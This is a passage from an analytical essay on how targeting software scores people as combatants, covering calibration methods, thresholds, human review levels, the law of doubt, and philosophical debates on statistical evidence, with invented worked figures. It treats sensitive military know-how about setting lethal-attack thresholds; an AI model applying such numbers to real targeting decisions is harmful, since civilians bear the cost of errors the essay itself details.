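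When examples are few, a strict ceiling on one kind of error causes many more errors of the other kind. Tong and colleagues also tried to predict state-led mass killings from 6,365 records, of which only 60 preceded a killing. They treated missing a killing as the serious error, and suggested a ceiling of 20 per cent on missed killings, with 90 per cent confidence, to keep false alarms to 40 per cent of the cases where no killing followed.

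When combatants are rare, the ceiling on the false positive rate has to be very low. In the earlier invented population of 98,000 civilians and 2,000 combatants, a 5 per cent false positive rate would flag 4,900 civilians. Even if the program found every combatant, 71 per cent of the people flagged would be civilians. To cut that share to 10 per cent while finding 1,400 combatants, the army would need a ceiling of about 0.16 per cent, and at least 1,900 known civilians to set it.

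The newest software, *HNPclassifier* (2026), extends the approach to more than two ranked classes and allows a separate ceiling for each, so an army could in principle set a stricter ceiling for medical staff than for other civilians. Each extra class needs its own set of confirmed cases.

*Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) limits the false discovery rate instead, which is closer to what a commander wants to know. The method compares each candidate with known negative cases. In an invented example, if 15 of 10,000 known civilians score above a threshold, then roughly 150 civilians at most should score above it in a population of 100,000. If the program flags 1,600 residents, the estimated error rate is 9.4 per cent, which satisfies a limit of 10 per cent. But the limit applies to the average across the list. If a slightly lower threshold flagged 1,700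 residents and 17 of the known civilians, the list would still pass at 10 per cent, although about 20 of the 100 added residents would be civilians. Soloff and colleagues offer a stricter procedure that limits the chance of error for the last name on the list.

### Conformal prediction and the same pack of cards

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. Aaron Roth, who co-invented the Reconcile procedure, explained conformal prediction at a 2022 workshop on AI for the US Army, which the National Academies summarised in *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023).

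In an invented example, an army has data on 999 people of known status who were not used to train the program. For each person, it calculates how far the program's score for the true label fell short of 1, and sorts these shortfalls from smallest to largest. For a 90 per cent guarantee, it takes the 900th, which is 0.80. A new person's set of labels includes every label with a shortfall of no more than 0.80. For a man with a combatant score of 0.73, the shortfall is 0.27 for "combatant" and 0.73 for "civilian", so his set contains both labels. For a man with a combatant score of 0.85, the shortfall for "civilian" is 0.85, so his set contains only "combatant".

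The guarantee is an average over everyone, and Roth warned that a group making up less than 5 per cent of the population might get no correct sets. Combatants are often such a group. Suppose a program returned "combatant" alone for 2,000 civilians and "civilian" alone for all 2,000 combatants, and was right about the other 96,000 people. A 95 per cent guarantee would hold even though every person the program flagged was a civilian. Calibrating separately on known combatants would rule this out, because about 95 per cent of them would have to get a set that includes "combatant". Doing the same for civilians would cap the false positive rate.

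All of these guarantees require the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change any of the probabilities. A man in the field must therefore be like one more of the test cases. *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values* (2025) states the same condition for conformal shortlists. The Neyman-Pearson method requires a similar condition for civilians, but it still works if the base rate changes, because the number of combatants does not affect how civilians score.

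War often breaks this condition, which can fail even for peacetime electricity use. Using Australian electricity data, *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) found that ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90 per cent target for a long stretch as conditions drifted. Giving recent cases more weight kept it near the target, but an army would need recent cases with confirmed labels to do the same.

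For one new version of the method, *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) proves how much of the guarantee survives when the cases are independent but conditions drift:

guaranteed share ≥ 1 − 2α − 2 × (average distance between past conditions and the present).

Here α is the chosen error level. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that past and present conditions give to any event, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. With α at 0.05, the guarantee is 90 per cent without drift, 70 per cent at an average distance of 0.10 and zero at 0.45. Actual performance may be better, but an army would struggle to tell which guarantee applies. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) says that estimating this distance directly from data is impractical and that no guarantee can hold for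 arbitrary new conditions.

Roth presented another algorithm that tolerates unexpected changes and covers overlapping groups. It corrects itself as true labels come in, but in war those labels may take a year to arrive or never arrive.

### Planning for the worst case

An army that cannot calibrate its scores might still believe that they are off by no more than a certain amount. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) works out the best threshold for that situation. It chooses the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the results of the chosen threshold and those of the best threshold in hindsight. Suppose every score could be wrong by up to 0.10 in either direction. A threshold based on the harm of each kind of error then stays the same if it is between 0.10 and 0.90. Above 0.90 the adjusted threshold rises quickly, and from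 0.95 upwards the best policy is to act on no score.

Regret includes both missed combatants and wrongful attacks, and the scores might as easily be too low as too high. An officer who worried mainly about wrongful attacks could assume every score is 0.10 too high, which gives stricter results.

| Cost-based threshold | Smallest worst-case regret | Every score assumed 0.10 too high |
|---|---|---|
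| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 0.93 | 0.96 | attack nobody |
| 0.95 | attack nobody | attack nobody |
| 0.99 | attack nobody | attack nobody |

An army that regards a wrongful attack as 19 times as bad as a missed combatant needs scores with a possible error below 0.10 before they alone can justify any attack. If the possible error is 0.30, the regret rule raises a threshold of 0.73 only to 0.76, while the pessimistic officer would attack nobody.

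Rothblum and Yona tested their approach on 2,159 patients with brain injuries. Their model was poorly calibrated for patients who had been short of oxygen, and at some thresholds using it was worse than having no model. Allowing for an average error of 0.20 removed almost all of that harm, but when the model had plenty of training data, such a large allowance threw away useful predictions. An army that cannot check its scores in the field has little basis for choosing an allowance of 0.10 over one of 0.30.

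A decision may not require full calibration. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, show that a cautious decision-maker can act on the scores as if they were fully calibrated, provided they are right on average within each group that receives the same action. With a single threshold, the average score must match the share of combatants separately among the people above it and the people below it. Checking this takes two comparisons instead of one for every score band, although the second requires investigating people whom the army did not flag.

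At the other extreme, a decision-maker who thinks the scores could mean anything picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. If a wrongful attack is worse than a missed combatant, this means never attacking on the score alone. The rule is crude because it ignores probabilities. If a missed combatant were even slightly worse than a wrongful attack, the rule would require attacking everyone. A better reason for refusing to act on the score alone is that analysts can still use it to decide whom to investigate. RUSI recommends confirming an identification through other kinds of intelligence unless the certainty is close to 100 per cent, and hopefully even then.

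### When checking beats both attacking and leaving alone

The cost formula offers two choices, but an analyst can often wait for more evidence. Doctors have the same option when they can order a test, and de Rooij and colleagues give formulas for the range of probabilities in which testing is the best choice. Let *R* be the cost ratio, *h* the share of combatants whom a check correctly confirms and *f* the share of civilians whom it wrongly confirms. Checking is best between

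lower limit = *fR* ÷ (*fR* + *h*) and

upper limit = (1 − *f*)*R* ÷ [(1 − *f*)*R* + 1 − *h*].

Suppose that a day of drone surveillance identifies 90 per cent of combatants correctly but also mistakes 10 per cent of civilians for combatants, and that *R* is 2.7, which sets the threshold at 0.73. If surveillance has no drawbacks, checking is best for scores between 0.23 and 0.96. Outside that range, the check could not change the decision, because a lower score would stay below the threshold even after a confirmation and a higher score would stay above it even if surveillance failed to confirm.

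The main drawback of a check is usually the delay, because the man may leave. The next table, which also uses invented figures, gives the expected harm for 100 men with the same calibrated score, counting a missed combatant as 1 and a wrongful attack as 2.7. The last column shows what share of the combatants could escape during the check before checking stopped being the best choice.

| Score | Attack now | Leave alone | Check first, no escapes | Escapes that cancel the benefit |
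|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 216 | 20 | 24 | checking is never best |
| 0.50 | 135 | 50 | 19 | 70 per cent |
| 0.73 | 73 | 73 | 15 | 89 per cent |
| 0.85 | 41 | 85 | 13 | 37 per cent |
| 0.95 | 14 | 95 | 11 | 3 per cent |

Waiting is better at a score of 0.73 unless almost nine in ten combatants would get away, but at 0.95 waiting is worse if more than three in a hundred would. Time pressure is therefore a much stronger argument for acting on a high score than on a middling one, provided the high score is calibrated. If an overconfident program gives 0.95 to a group of people of whom only 73 per cent are combatants, the analyst will attack at once when waiting would have been far better.

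Urgency can shift the whole range of probabilities in which it is best to check before acting. In one study that de Rooij and colleagues review, testing was the best choice for a stable hospital patient with HIV and possible tuberculosis if the probability of tuberculosis was between 8 and 97 per cent. For an unstable patient, the range was 0.08 to 23 per cent, and above that doctors should treat at once. The range would shift similarly if a man seemed about to fire on a patrol, because failing to identify him as a combatant would do much more harm. The check must also add new information, which a copied report does not.

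### Fewer human checks when the software is confident

Analysts cannot check everyone, so an army has to decide which cases they review. In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff of the US Army War College propose adjusting the level of human involvement according to the software's confidence. They are considering a large war with thousands of targets a day, many of them vehicles and other equipment. They argue that if an analyst had to inspect every detection, a queue would form and the enemy might strike first.

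One controller sets the level of human involvement according to the classifier's confidence and the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets on a dial. Each input can be low, moderate or high, which gives nine rules. When both are low, human involvement is at its maximum and a person verifies every step. When both are high, involvement is at its minimum and software does everything except the final authorisation, which always belongs to a human. At the moderate level of involvement, a person steps in if either the classifier's confidence or the assessment of risk to civilians and friendly forces misses a strict threshold.

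The controller uses fuzzy logic, which lets an input belong partly to two categories and so avoids sudden jumps. In the paper's example, a risk tolerance of 33 counts as half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 counts as half moderate and half high. Four of the nine rules then apply with equal weight, and the controller averages their results.

Focusing attention on doubtful cases makes sense if the scores are calibrated, since the table above shows that checks are most valuable in the middle of the range. Lowrance and colleagues, however, treat the softmax outputs of a neural network as probabilities. They acknowledge that classifiers make mistakes on unfamiliar images, such as winter scenes after training on summer ones, but neither of the controller's inputs indicates that a scene is unfamiliar. An overconfident network would therefore get the least scrutiny in the cases that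 most needed it. Most of the mistakes made by the experimental missile detector, which was 90 per cent confident and right about 25 per cent of the time, would have gone through the fast route.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 detections skip inspection with an average confidence of 0.97. If the scores are calibrated, about 18 of the 600 are wrong. If only 80 per cent are right, 120 are wrong, and the officer who gives the final authorisation is the first person who could notice.

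Lowrance and colleagues prefer the dial to a confidence threshold because they think commanders would find it hard to relate a threshold to risk. But a setting of 33 does not correspond to any error rate or relative weighting of errors, so a commander cannot tell how many wrongful attacks it allows. The dial also merges risk to the commander's own troops with risk to civilians, and a commander who accepts more risk to civilians to reduce risk to troops should have to say so.

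The proposal was a design without experimental results, and it recommends testing. It also suggests that the controller could eventually learn how much oversight to require from whether humans had to correct its past decisions. But people correct fewer mistakes when they review fewer cases, so the controller might wrongly learn that checks are unnecessary. Analysts could guard against this by inspecting a random sample of the confident detections as well as the doubtful ones. If they checked 59 randomly chosen confident detections against reliable evidence and found no mistakes, they could be 95 per cent confident that the error rate among all the confident detections was below about 5 per cent.

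## How certain must an attacker be under law and ethics?

An army cannot set its threshold only by weighing harms, because the law of war has a rule about doubt. Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and covers wars between states, requires an attacker to treat someone as a civilian "in case of doubt whether a person is a civilian". Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is lawful. More than 170 states have ratified the treaty, though the United States has not. The duty to verify probably also binds states that never ratified it and applies in wars against armed groups, but lawyers dispute whether the rule of doubt does too.

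Read literally, Article 50(1) would forbid almost every attack, because attackers are almost never completely certain. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, point out that states have always attacked some targets despite some doubt, so the question is how much doubt is too much. The diplomats who drafted the treaty left that open. They rejected a proposal from Belgium and the United Kingdom to presume that a person was a civilian until there were reasonable grounds to think he was about to commit a hostile act. Since then, the main point of agreement has been the minimum requirement that nobody may attack on mere speculation. That requirement rules out relying on a score with no evidence behind it, but it does not settle whether 0.73 is enough.

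States and lawyers also disagree about what an attacker must be certain of. Schmitt and Schauss, like the United States, hold that a force may attack any member of an organised armed group except its medical and religious staff. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would allow attacks at any time only on members with a "continuous combat function", and on others only while they directly take part in fighting. In an invented example, 100 people each have a calibrated score of 0.73 for membership, and 73 of them are members. Of those 73, 15 do only clerical work and the other 58 have a continuous combat function. The chance that the law allows an attack at any time on a given person among the 100 is 73 per cent on the first view and 58 per cent on the second.

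### "Substantial doubt" and "near certainty"

Under the British military manual, a person is presumed to be a civilian only in cases of "substantial doubt", and this rule does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops or preserve the military situation. Under Norway's manual, an attacker weighs the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking. Denmark's manual lists cases in which the presumption of civilian status does not apply. A group of experts on air and missile warfare defined the relevant doubt as the amount that would make a reasonable attacker hold back in similar circumstances, which gives a commander little guidance on how much doubt is too much.

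From 2015, the US Law of War Manual stated that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status, and warned that such a presumption would ignore the realities of war and encourage fighters to hide among civilians. Since July 2023, it has instead required commanders to presume that people are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are lawful targets. Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's general counsel, describes this as a legal duty in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, but adds that commanders may still make quick decisions based on a good-faith assessment of what they know.

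Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at West Point, criticise the change in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), published by Articles of War. They argue that the treaty's rule applies only when there is doubt, while the new American presumption applies from the start, even when nobody doubts the target's status. They fear that soldiers will hesitate and that critics will more readily accuse soldiers of unlawful killing.

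In another respect the new wording may demand very little, because evidence can "indicate" something without making it likely. In the earlier invented example, an informant's list raised the probability that a person was a combatant from 2 to 17 per cent. The list indicated membership, but 83 per cent of the people on it were civilians. If any such evidence were enough to overcome the presumption, the presumption would protect few of those civilians.

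American forces have also used two other phrases, which people easily mistake for legal standards.

| Standard | Where it applies | Status |
|---|---|---|
| "In case of doubt", treat as a civilian | Wars between states that have ratified Protocol I | Treaty law |
| "Substantial doubt" | British forces | Britain's reading of the treaty |
| "Reasonable certainty" that the target is legitimate | American ground forces in Afghanistan and Iraq | Rules of engagement |
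| "Near certainty" about the target, and that no non-combatants will be hurt | American counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, under a 2013 policy | Policy |
| Presume protection unless information "indicates" otherwise | All American forces since July 2023 | The Pentagon's view of the law |

None of these standards sets a numerical threshold. "Near certainty" is presumably stricter than "reasonable certainty", and few people would call 0.73 near certainty when it leaves a 27 per cent chance of error. Two competent lawyers could both read the rule correctly and still disagree about whether 0.73 amounts to reasonable certainty. Policy can also change faster than law, as it did when President Trump lifted the near-certainty requirement in part of Somalia.

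A standard without a number depends heavily on the people who interpret it. In *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), Human Rights Watch accuses Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, of deliberately weakening the safeguards around American operations. He removed senior military lawyers and abolished teams that worked to limit harm to civilians. Such changes can lower the certainty that commanders require in practice, even if the manual stays the same.

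### Should a commander need less certainty than a clerk?

Schmitt and Schauss think an attacker may accept more doubt about a suspected enemy commander than about a suspected clerk, and therefore oppose any single threshold. They argue that a fixed standard would fit neither the law nor the way armies choose targets. ICRC guidance from 2009, for example, ties the standard of doubt to the certainty that an attacker can reasonably achieve, given the available intelligence, the urgency and the harm that a mistake would do. The law accepts a similar balance in the rule of proportionality, which allows an attack to cause more incidental harm to civilians if its expected military advantage is greater.

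They express their view as a formula. An attack is lawful if

value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it > value of the unintended harm × probability of causing it.

The probability of achieving the effect is itself the product of three things: the chance that the target is correctly identified, the chance that the strike kills him, and the strength of the link between his death and the desired effect. The probability of unintended harm is the chance of misidentification multiplied by the chance that the strike kills. For a person, the chance of killing is normally the same on both sides, so it cancels out. If *p* is the probability that the man is a lawful target, the condition becomes

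*p* > harm ÷ (harm + value × link).

This is the cost-ratio formula from decision theory in legal form. The values in the next table are invented, including the 27 for the harm of killing a misidentified civilian.

| Suspected target | Value of the effect | Link | Probability required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Ordinary fighter | 10 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Commander whom the group can partly replace | 50 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
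| Commander whom the group cannot replace | 50 | 1 | 0.35 |

Schmitt and Schauss offer the formula only as a way of thinking and warn against applying it mechanically, because nobody can measure these values exactly. Even so, as the last row shows, the formula permits an attack on a man who is more likely to be a civilian than a combatant if the suspected target is important enough. Schmitt and Schauss accept that a valuable target may justify "a significant likelihood of misidentification", and they set no minimum level of certainty apart from the ban on speculation. It is hard to see how a rule that protects people in case of doubt could allow an attack at 0.35.

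Adil Haque, a legal scholar whose work Schmitt and Schauss discuss, argues that an attacker must at least reasonably believe that the person is a lawful target. The evidence for this must clearly outweigh the evidence against it and be substantial enough to justify forming a belief at all. Above that minimum, Haque's standard rises as the danger of holding back falls. Suppose a soldier sees three armed men. If they pose no immediate threat, the soldier must be "reasonably convinced" that they are insurgents. If they seem about to attack a similar number of people, the soldier need only be "reasonably confident", and if they threaten a much larger number, a reasonable belief is enough. Haque's reason is that killing an innocent person is morally worse than failing to stop someone who may kill. Schmitt and Schauss reply that this brings outside ideas into the law.

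Geoffrey Corn, another legal scholar, borrows increasingly strict standards from American law. Attacking enemy soldiers and military equipment would require only reasonable suspicion, and attacking an ordinarily civilian object would require probable cause. Attacking a civilian suspected of taking part in the fighting would require evidence that the suspicion was more likely than not to be correct. Unconventional targets far from active fighting would require something like clear and convincing proof. Only "more likely than not" translates obviously into a number, which is anything above 50 per cent. A calibrated score of 0.73 would meet that standard but might not count as clear and convincing proof.

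Armies that use targeting software may have to be more explicit about how certain an attacker must be. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, argues that an army using such systems has to define the exact level of certainty below which there is "doubt". He gives 80 per cent as an example and says that the level can never be below 50 per cent. The level may vary with the target and the situation, so an army could write down a figure for each type of case before an operation and still take account of the context that Schmitt and Schauss value. Investigators could then check whether commanders had followed those figures. But a written limit of 80 per cent protects civilians only if the scores are calibrated.

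### Measuring errors as a legal duty

Article 57 deals with doubt by requiring the attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian. "Feasible" usually means practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf interprets this to mean that an army must take a precaution if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, such as delay, extra staff or targets who escape.

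Wolf argues that this duty covers every stage at which a mistake could lead to an attack on a civilian, whereas most legal discussion of targeting software applies it to the officer who reviews the output. In one of his examples, an army carefully establishes that a factory is a military objective, then orders its pilots to fly so high that they can't tell it from civilian factories nearby. If the duty covered only the first step, the army could lawfully bomb a civilian factory through carelessness in the second.

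For a combatant score, two of the precautions come before an analyst sees any names. The first is to establish the error rate, because without it an army cannot tell whether its method distinguishes civilians from combatants well enough to be lawful. Wolf adds that using software with an extremely high error rate may amount to an indiscriminate attack if human reviewers fail to correct the errors. An army that could feasibly have measured its error rate but did not would therefore have breached the duty to verify, even if the software later proved accurate. The reported audit of Lavender would count as such a precaution, but lowering the threshold afterwards would require a new audit.

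The second precaution is to choose a sufficient probability. Suppose people who show every feature on a list have a 99 per cent probability of being targets, but only half of all targets show every feature. Requiring only 90 per cent of the features would identify more targets, but would also mistake more civilians for targets. Wolf says the commander has to quantify these effects and weigh them against each other. A commander who just kept the supplier's default threshold would therefore have skipped part of the duty to verify.

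Wolf lets military disadvantage influence how high the probability must be, which is in tension with the rule of doubt in Article 50(1). The article does not mention military disadvantage, although Britain and Norway read it in. Wolf partly answers this by treating feasibility as a question that arises only once an attack meets the minimum standard of distinction, the basic duty to tell civilians from combatants. On that view, no military disadvantage could justify going below the minimum. But Wolf does not say where the minimum lies, so an army following the argument would have to choose a number without knowing which numbers are lawful.

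A legal limit on errors would also have to specify which error rate it covers. Wolf's phrase "rate of false positives" does not settle this, because the one error in 100 in the 99 per cent example is a false discovery rate. Suppose the law set a limit of 1 per cent. In the earlier invented population of 2,000 combatants and 98,000 civilians, the software found 1,400 of the combatants. If the limit applied to the false positive rate, the software could also flag 980 civilians. If it applied to the false discovery rate, the software could flag only 14. An army and its critics could each claim that the law supported them because they used the same words for different fractions.

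Article 57 concerns the "objectives to be attacked", so the false discovery rate fits it better than the false positive rate, which is still useful for judging how much danger the software creates for civilians in general. Neither rate is enough to decide about one man, because the error rate among people with the lowest scores on the list can be much higher than the average. Article 50(1) protects "a person", so the relevant figure is the error rate among people with the same score.

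Even a well-tested score may not be enough by itself. According to the ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, an attacker who relies solely on one system's output to decide whether a target is lawful is unlikely to have met the duty to assess all the available information.

### The case against numbers

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, objects to the growing use of numbers in these decisions. Her main concern is the rule of proportionality. American forces used cut-off values for expected civilian deaths, and a strike below the cut-off could go ahead without higher approval. Dorsey argues that such figures replace the case-by-case judgement the law requires, encourage officers to see civilians as data points and create an illusion of precision. Commanders find proportionality difficult, and she thinks it should be, because lives are at stake.

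Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that software that identifies and selects targets can limit or even exclude human judgement in legally important decisions.

The objection to numbers is stronger for proportionality than for identification, because no count of past cases could establish how many civilian lives a military advantage is worth. Whether a man belongs to an armed group, by contrast, is a question of fact, and an army can count how often its answers are right. Dorsey also says that data-driven systems cannot cope with ambiguity, but a calibrated probability expresses uncertainty. Her objection still applies to the threshold, because deciding how many mistaken attacks to accept is a moral choice. An officer who sees only "0.73: target" may not notice that somebody has already made that choice.

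Defenders of numerical scores can reply that human judgement has an error rate too. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why a method that uses software must make more mistakes than one that does not. Even a simple human check, such as confirming that a target is male, sometimes fails because the operator is tired or inexperienced. The human analysts who outperformed Maven still failed to identify about one object in six correctly. If, in a hypothetical case, an experienced commander approves 100 targets without seeing any score and 30 of them are civilians, the error rate is 30 per cent even if nobody calculates it. An army that does not count such errors cannot know whether its own rate is lower.

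Dorsey could answer that a number on the screen changes a commander's judgement as well as measuring it. That is a reason to be careful about what commanders see, but an army could still measure how often its commanders were wrong by auditing past decisions, without showing any of them a score.

### A stadium with 270 tickets

Even if an army's scores are calibrated and its threshold is lawful, there is still something troubling about killing a man because 73 per cent of the people who resemble him are combatants. Legal philosophers have long argued about a similar problem that arises in trials.

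In an example adapted from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, a stadium sells 270 tickets but has 1,000 people in its seats, so 730 of them must have climbed the fence. The owner picks a spectator at random and sues him for the price of a ticket, with no evidence except these numbers. Civil courts generally require only that a claim be more likely than not to be true, and this one is 73 per cent likely. Yet most people think the spectator should not have to pay. If he did, the owner could win the same case against each of the 1,000 people, including the 270 who bought tickets.

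Now suppose a guard testifies that he saw this spectator climb the fence. The light was poor, and the chance that he is right is also 73 per cent. Many people would now accept a verdict against the spectator. The puzzle of statistical evidence is why the two cases seem different when the probability is the same.

Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed in 1986 that the difference is causal. If the spectator did climb the fence, his climbing caused the guard's testimony, whereas the number of tickets sold has no such connection to what this particular man did. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher suggested a related test in 2012, which they called sensitivity: whether the evidence would have been different if the accusation were false. If the spectator had bought a ticket, the guard would probably not have accused him, but the crowd would still have been full of people who had not paid. They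 argue that sensitivity matters in law because of incentives. If courts accepted the ticket count as proof, buying a ticket would not protect anyone from losing a lawsuit, so people would have less reason to buy one.

In the invented city described earlier, 219 of the 300 people with a certain phone record were combatants. An ambulance driver who loses phones under fire would have that record whether or not he had joined the armed group, so in his case the evidence is not sensitive. A fighter may have the same record because his commander orders him to change phones every month. His membership then caused the record, which satisfies Thomson's test. An analyst who sees only the phone record can't tell which explanation applies.

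Attacking people on the basis of a score can weaken civilians' incentive to stay out of an armed group, because staying out may not protect them. This worry is greatest when the score depends on traits such as age, sex or home district, which joining the group does not cause. It is much smaller when a drone has filmed the target firing a rocket. Vestner compares software that infers a person's role from behaviour to "signature strikes", in which forces attack people who fit a behavioural profile without knowing who they are. The worry applies to these attacks too if the war forces civilians into habits that raise their scores.

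A court holds people responsible for what they have done, but a combatant does not have to be guilty of anything to be a lawful target. Attacks are meant to weaken the enemy and prevent future harm, and people accept statistics more readily for prevention than for blame. Health officials may quarantine everyone on an aircraft because one passenger had a dangerous disease, even if most of the others are probably healthy. But a mistaken killing cannot be reversed, unlike a quarantine, which ends after a few weeks.

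### Killing when the facts are uncertain

Haque's second condition, that evidence must be substantial enough to justify forming a belief, offers one way to deal with a bare statistic. A score of 0.73 based on two facts about a man's phone may be perfectly calibrated, yet take no account of his job, his family or what he did last week. An officer could accept 0.73 as the best available estimate and still conclude that she knows too little to form a belief about whether he is a combatant.

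The philosopher Seth Lazar's *In Dubious Battle* (2018) rejects the idea that soldiers should apply a fixed threshold like the criminal courts' "beyond reasonable doubt". Lazar finds it more promising to use decision theory, combining the probabilities with moral weights so that killing an innocent person counts for much more than failing to save one.

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith described a problem with fixed thresholds in 2006. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and two unconnected men each have a 0.96 probability of being combatants. Attacking either man alone is permissible. But the probability that both are combatants is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 0.92, so a plan to attack both seems to fall short of the threshold. The answer should not depend on whether an officer describes the operation as two attacks or one. Adding up the expected harm avoids this problem, because two attacks carry twice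 the expected harm of one.

This method's recommendation depends on the weights. Suppose that killing one civilian is 20 times as bad as failing to save one person. At a score of 0.73, an attack would be justified only if a combatant left alone would kill more than seven people, since 20 × 0.27 ÷ 0.73 is about 7.4. Few ordinary fighters pose that much danger, although someone about to detonate a bomb in a market might. The figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out bystanders and the possibility of stopping the target another way.

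Lazar also argues, in *Sparing Civilians* (2015), that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was, on the killer's evidence, that the victim was innocent. On this view, killing a civilian who had been given a combatant probability of 0.73 is worse than killing one given 0.99. It does not obviously matter whether the probability came from phone records or a witness.

### Is all evidence statistical?

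Some theorists think the stadium puzzle rests on a false distinction between individual and statistical evidence. Frederick Schauer argues in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that evidence which seems to be about one individual also depends on generalisations. A court trusts the guard because people with similar eyesight, in similar light, are usually right. An analyst identifies a rifle in drone footage because similar shapes have usually turned out to be rifles. Both inferences apply what is generally true of a reference class to a single case. If this is acceptable for a witness, it is hard to see why it should be unacceptable for a phone record.

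Insisting on evidence about the individual can also lead to more civilian deaths. In a hypothetical case, an army can identify combatants from phone records with 95 per cent precision, or from informants' sightings with 80 per cent precision. If it relies on sightings because they seem more personal, it will attack 20 civilians in every 100 strikes instead of five. It would be hard to justify this method to the families of the additional 15 as the more respectful one. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher themselves doubt that courts should accept more mistakes just so they can say they knew the truth.

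Thomson's supporters can concede that all evidence leaves some probability of error, but they deny that the probability is all that matters. They think an attacker owes the man a reason specific to him, such as something he did, and that the behaviour of other people who share his phone habits does not qualify. They can also avoid the problem of the 15 additional deaths by requiring both a high calibrated probability and evidence connected with the man himself, but more combatants would then escape.

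The two sides therefore disagree about whether equally reliable evidence always gives an attacker equal permission to kill. This disagreement seldom affects the decision at 0.73, because anyone who thinks killing a civilian is much worse than missing an ordinary fighter will want more certainty anyway. It matters much more at 0.99. If a man's calibrated score is that high but comes entirely from phone records, Schauer's argument gives an officer no reason to treat it as weaker than an equally reliable sighting, while Thomson's gives her a reason to wait until somebody has seen what he is doing.

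## How do analysts and commanders read such a number?

An officer can weigh the evidence behind a score only if she knows what that evidence is, and she cannot learn that from 0.73 alone. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence agencies, has a rule meant to prevent this problem. Its Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to distinguish likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is how probable a claim is, while confidence is how good the basis for that judgement is, including the number and quality of the sources and how well the analysts understand the subject.

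### "Likely" and "high confidence"

Analysts who express a likelihood must use one of two sets of terms, each tied to a range of probabilities.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1 to 5 per cent |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5 to 20 per cent |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20 to 45 per cent |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45 to 55 per cent |
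| Likely | Probable | 55 to 80 per cent |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80 to 95 per cent |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95 to 99 per cent |

On the scale used in intelligence reports, "likely" covers both 0.56 and 0.73. If analysts call 100 people "likely" combatants, 20 to 45 of them could be civilians. "Nearly certain" begins at 95 per cent. The scale does not govern rules of engagement, so it does not define the "near certainty" that American policy has required for some counterterrorism strikes, though an officer who knew both the scale and the policy might assume that it did.

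Confidence is separate from this scale, because it can be high or low at any probability. Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times can have high confidence that its chance of landing heads is 50 per cent. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because a reader of "we have high confidence that he is likely a member" could easily conclude that his membership is almost certain. The rule grew out of the failed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which, according to the National Intelligence University, used confidence language without explaining it. That estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to demand better statements of uncertainty, and the first version of the directive followed in 2007.

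Intelligence analysts use "confidence" to describe the quality of evidence, but software that reports "73 per cent confidence" uses the word for a likelihood. In an invented example, two men each have a score of 0.73 in a population where 2 per cent of adults are combatants. The first man's score rests on one intercepted call, and the second man's on twenty independent sources of equal strength. If the intercept proves worthless, the first man's probability drops to 2 per cent, whereas if one of the twenty sources proves worthless, the second man's drops only to 68 per cent.

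If the officer has to decide at once and both scores are calibrated, the chance of a mistake is 27 per cent for either man. The difference matters when she has time to check, because an hour reviewing the recording could settle the first case but would barely affect the second. If her screen shows only 0.73, she cannot tell which case to spend the hour on.

Intelligence analysts do not always follow the official scale. A writer in The Cipher Brief, who has written and edited thousands of assessments, estimates that only a tiny percentage used it, and calls it restrictive and cumbersome. That is one person's experience, but it suggests that commanders should not assume "likely" in a report means 55 to 80 per cent, the range the scale gives it.

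### What explicit numbers make possible

Vague words can also mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military planners put the chance of success at about 30 per cent. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he thought the odds were favourable.

Words are also hard to score afterwards. *Too soon to tell* criticises an attempt to compare American intelligence reports with a prediction market in which intelligence staff bet on future events. The reports did not state probabilities for those events, so readers had to estimate the probability each report implied. Their estimates strongly resembled their own forecasts, so the comparison may have measured the readers' opinions as much as the reports. Numbers avoid this problem because an agency can compare them with what happened, find out whether its 0.73s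 are too high, and correct them.

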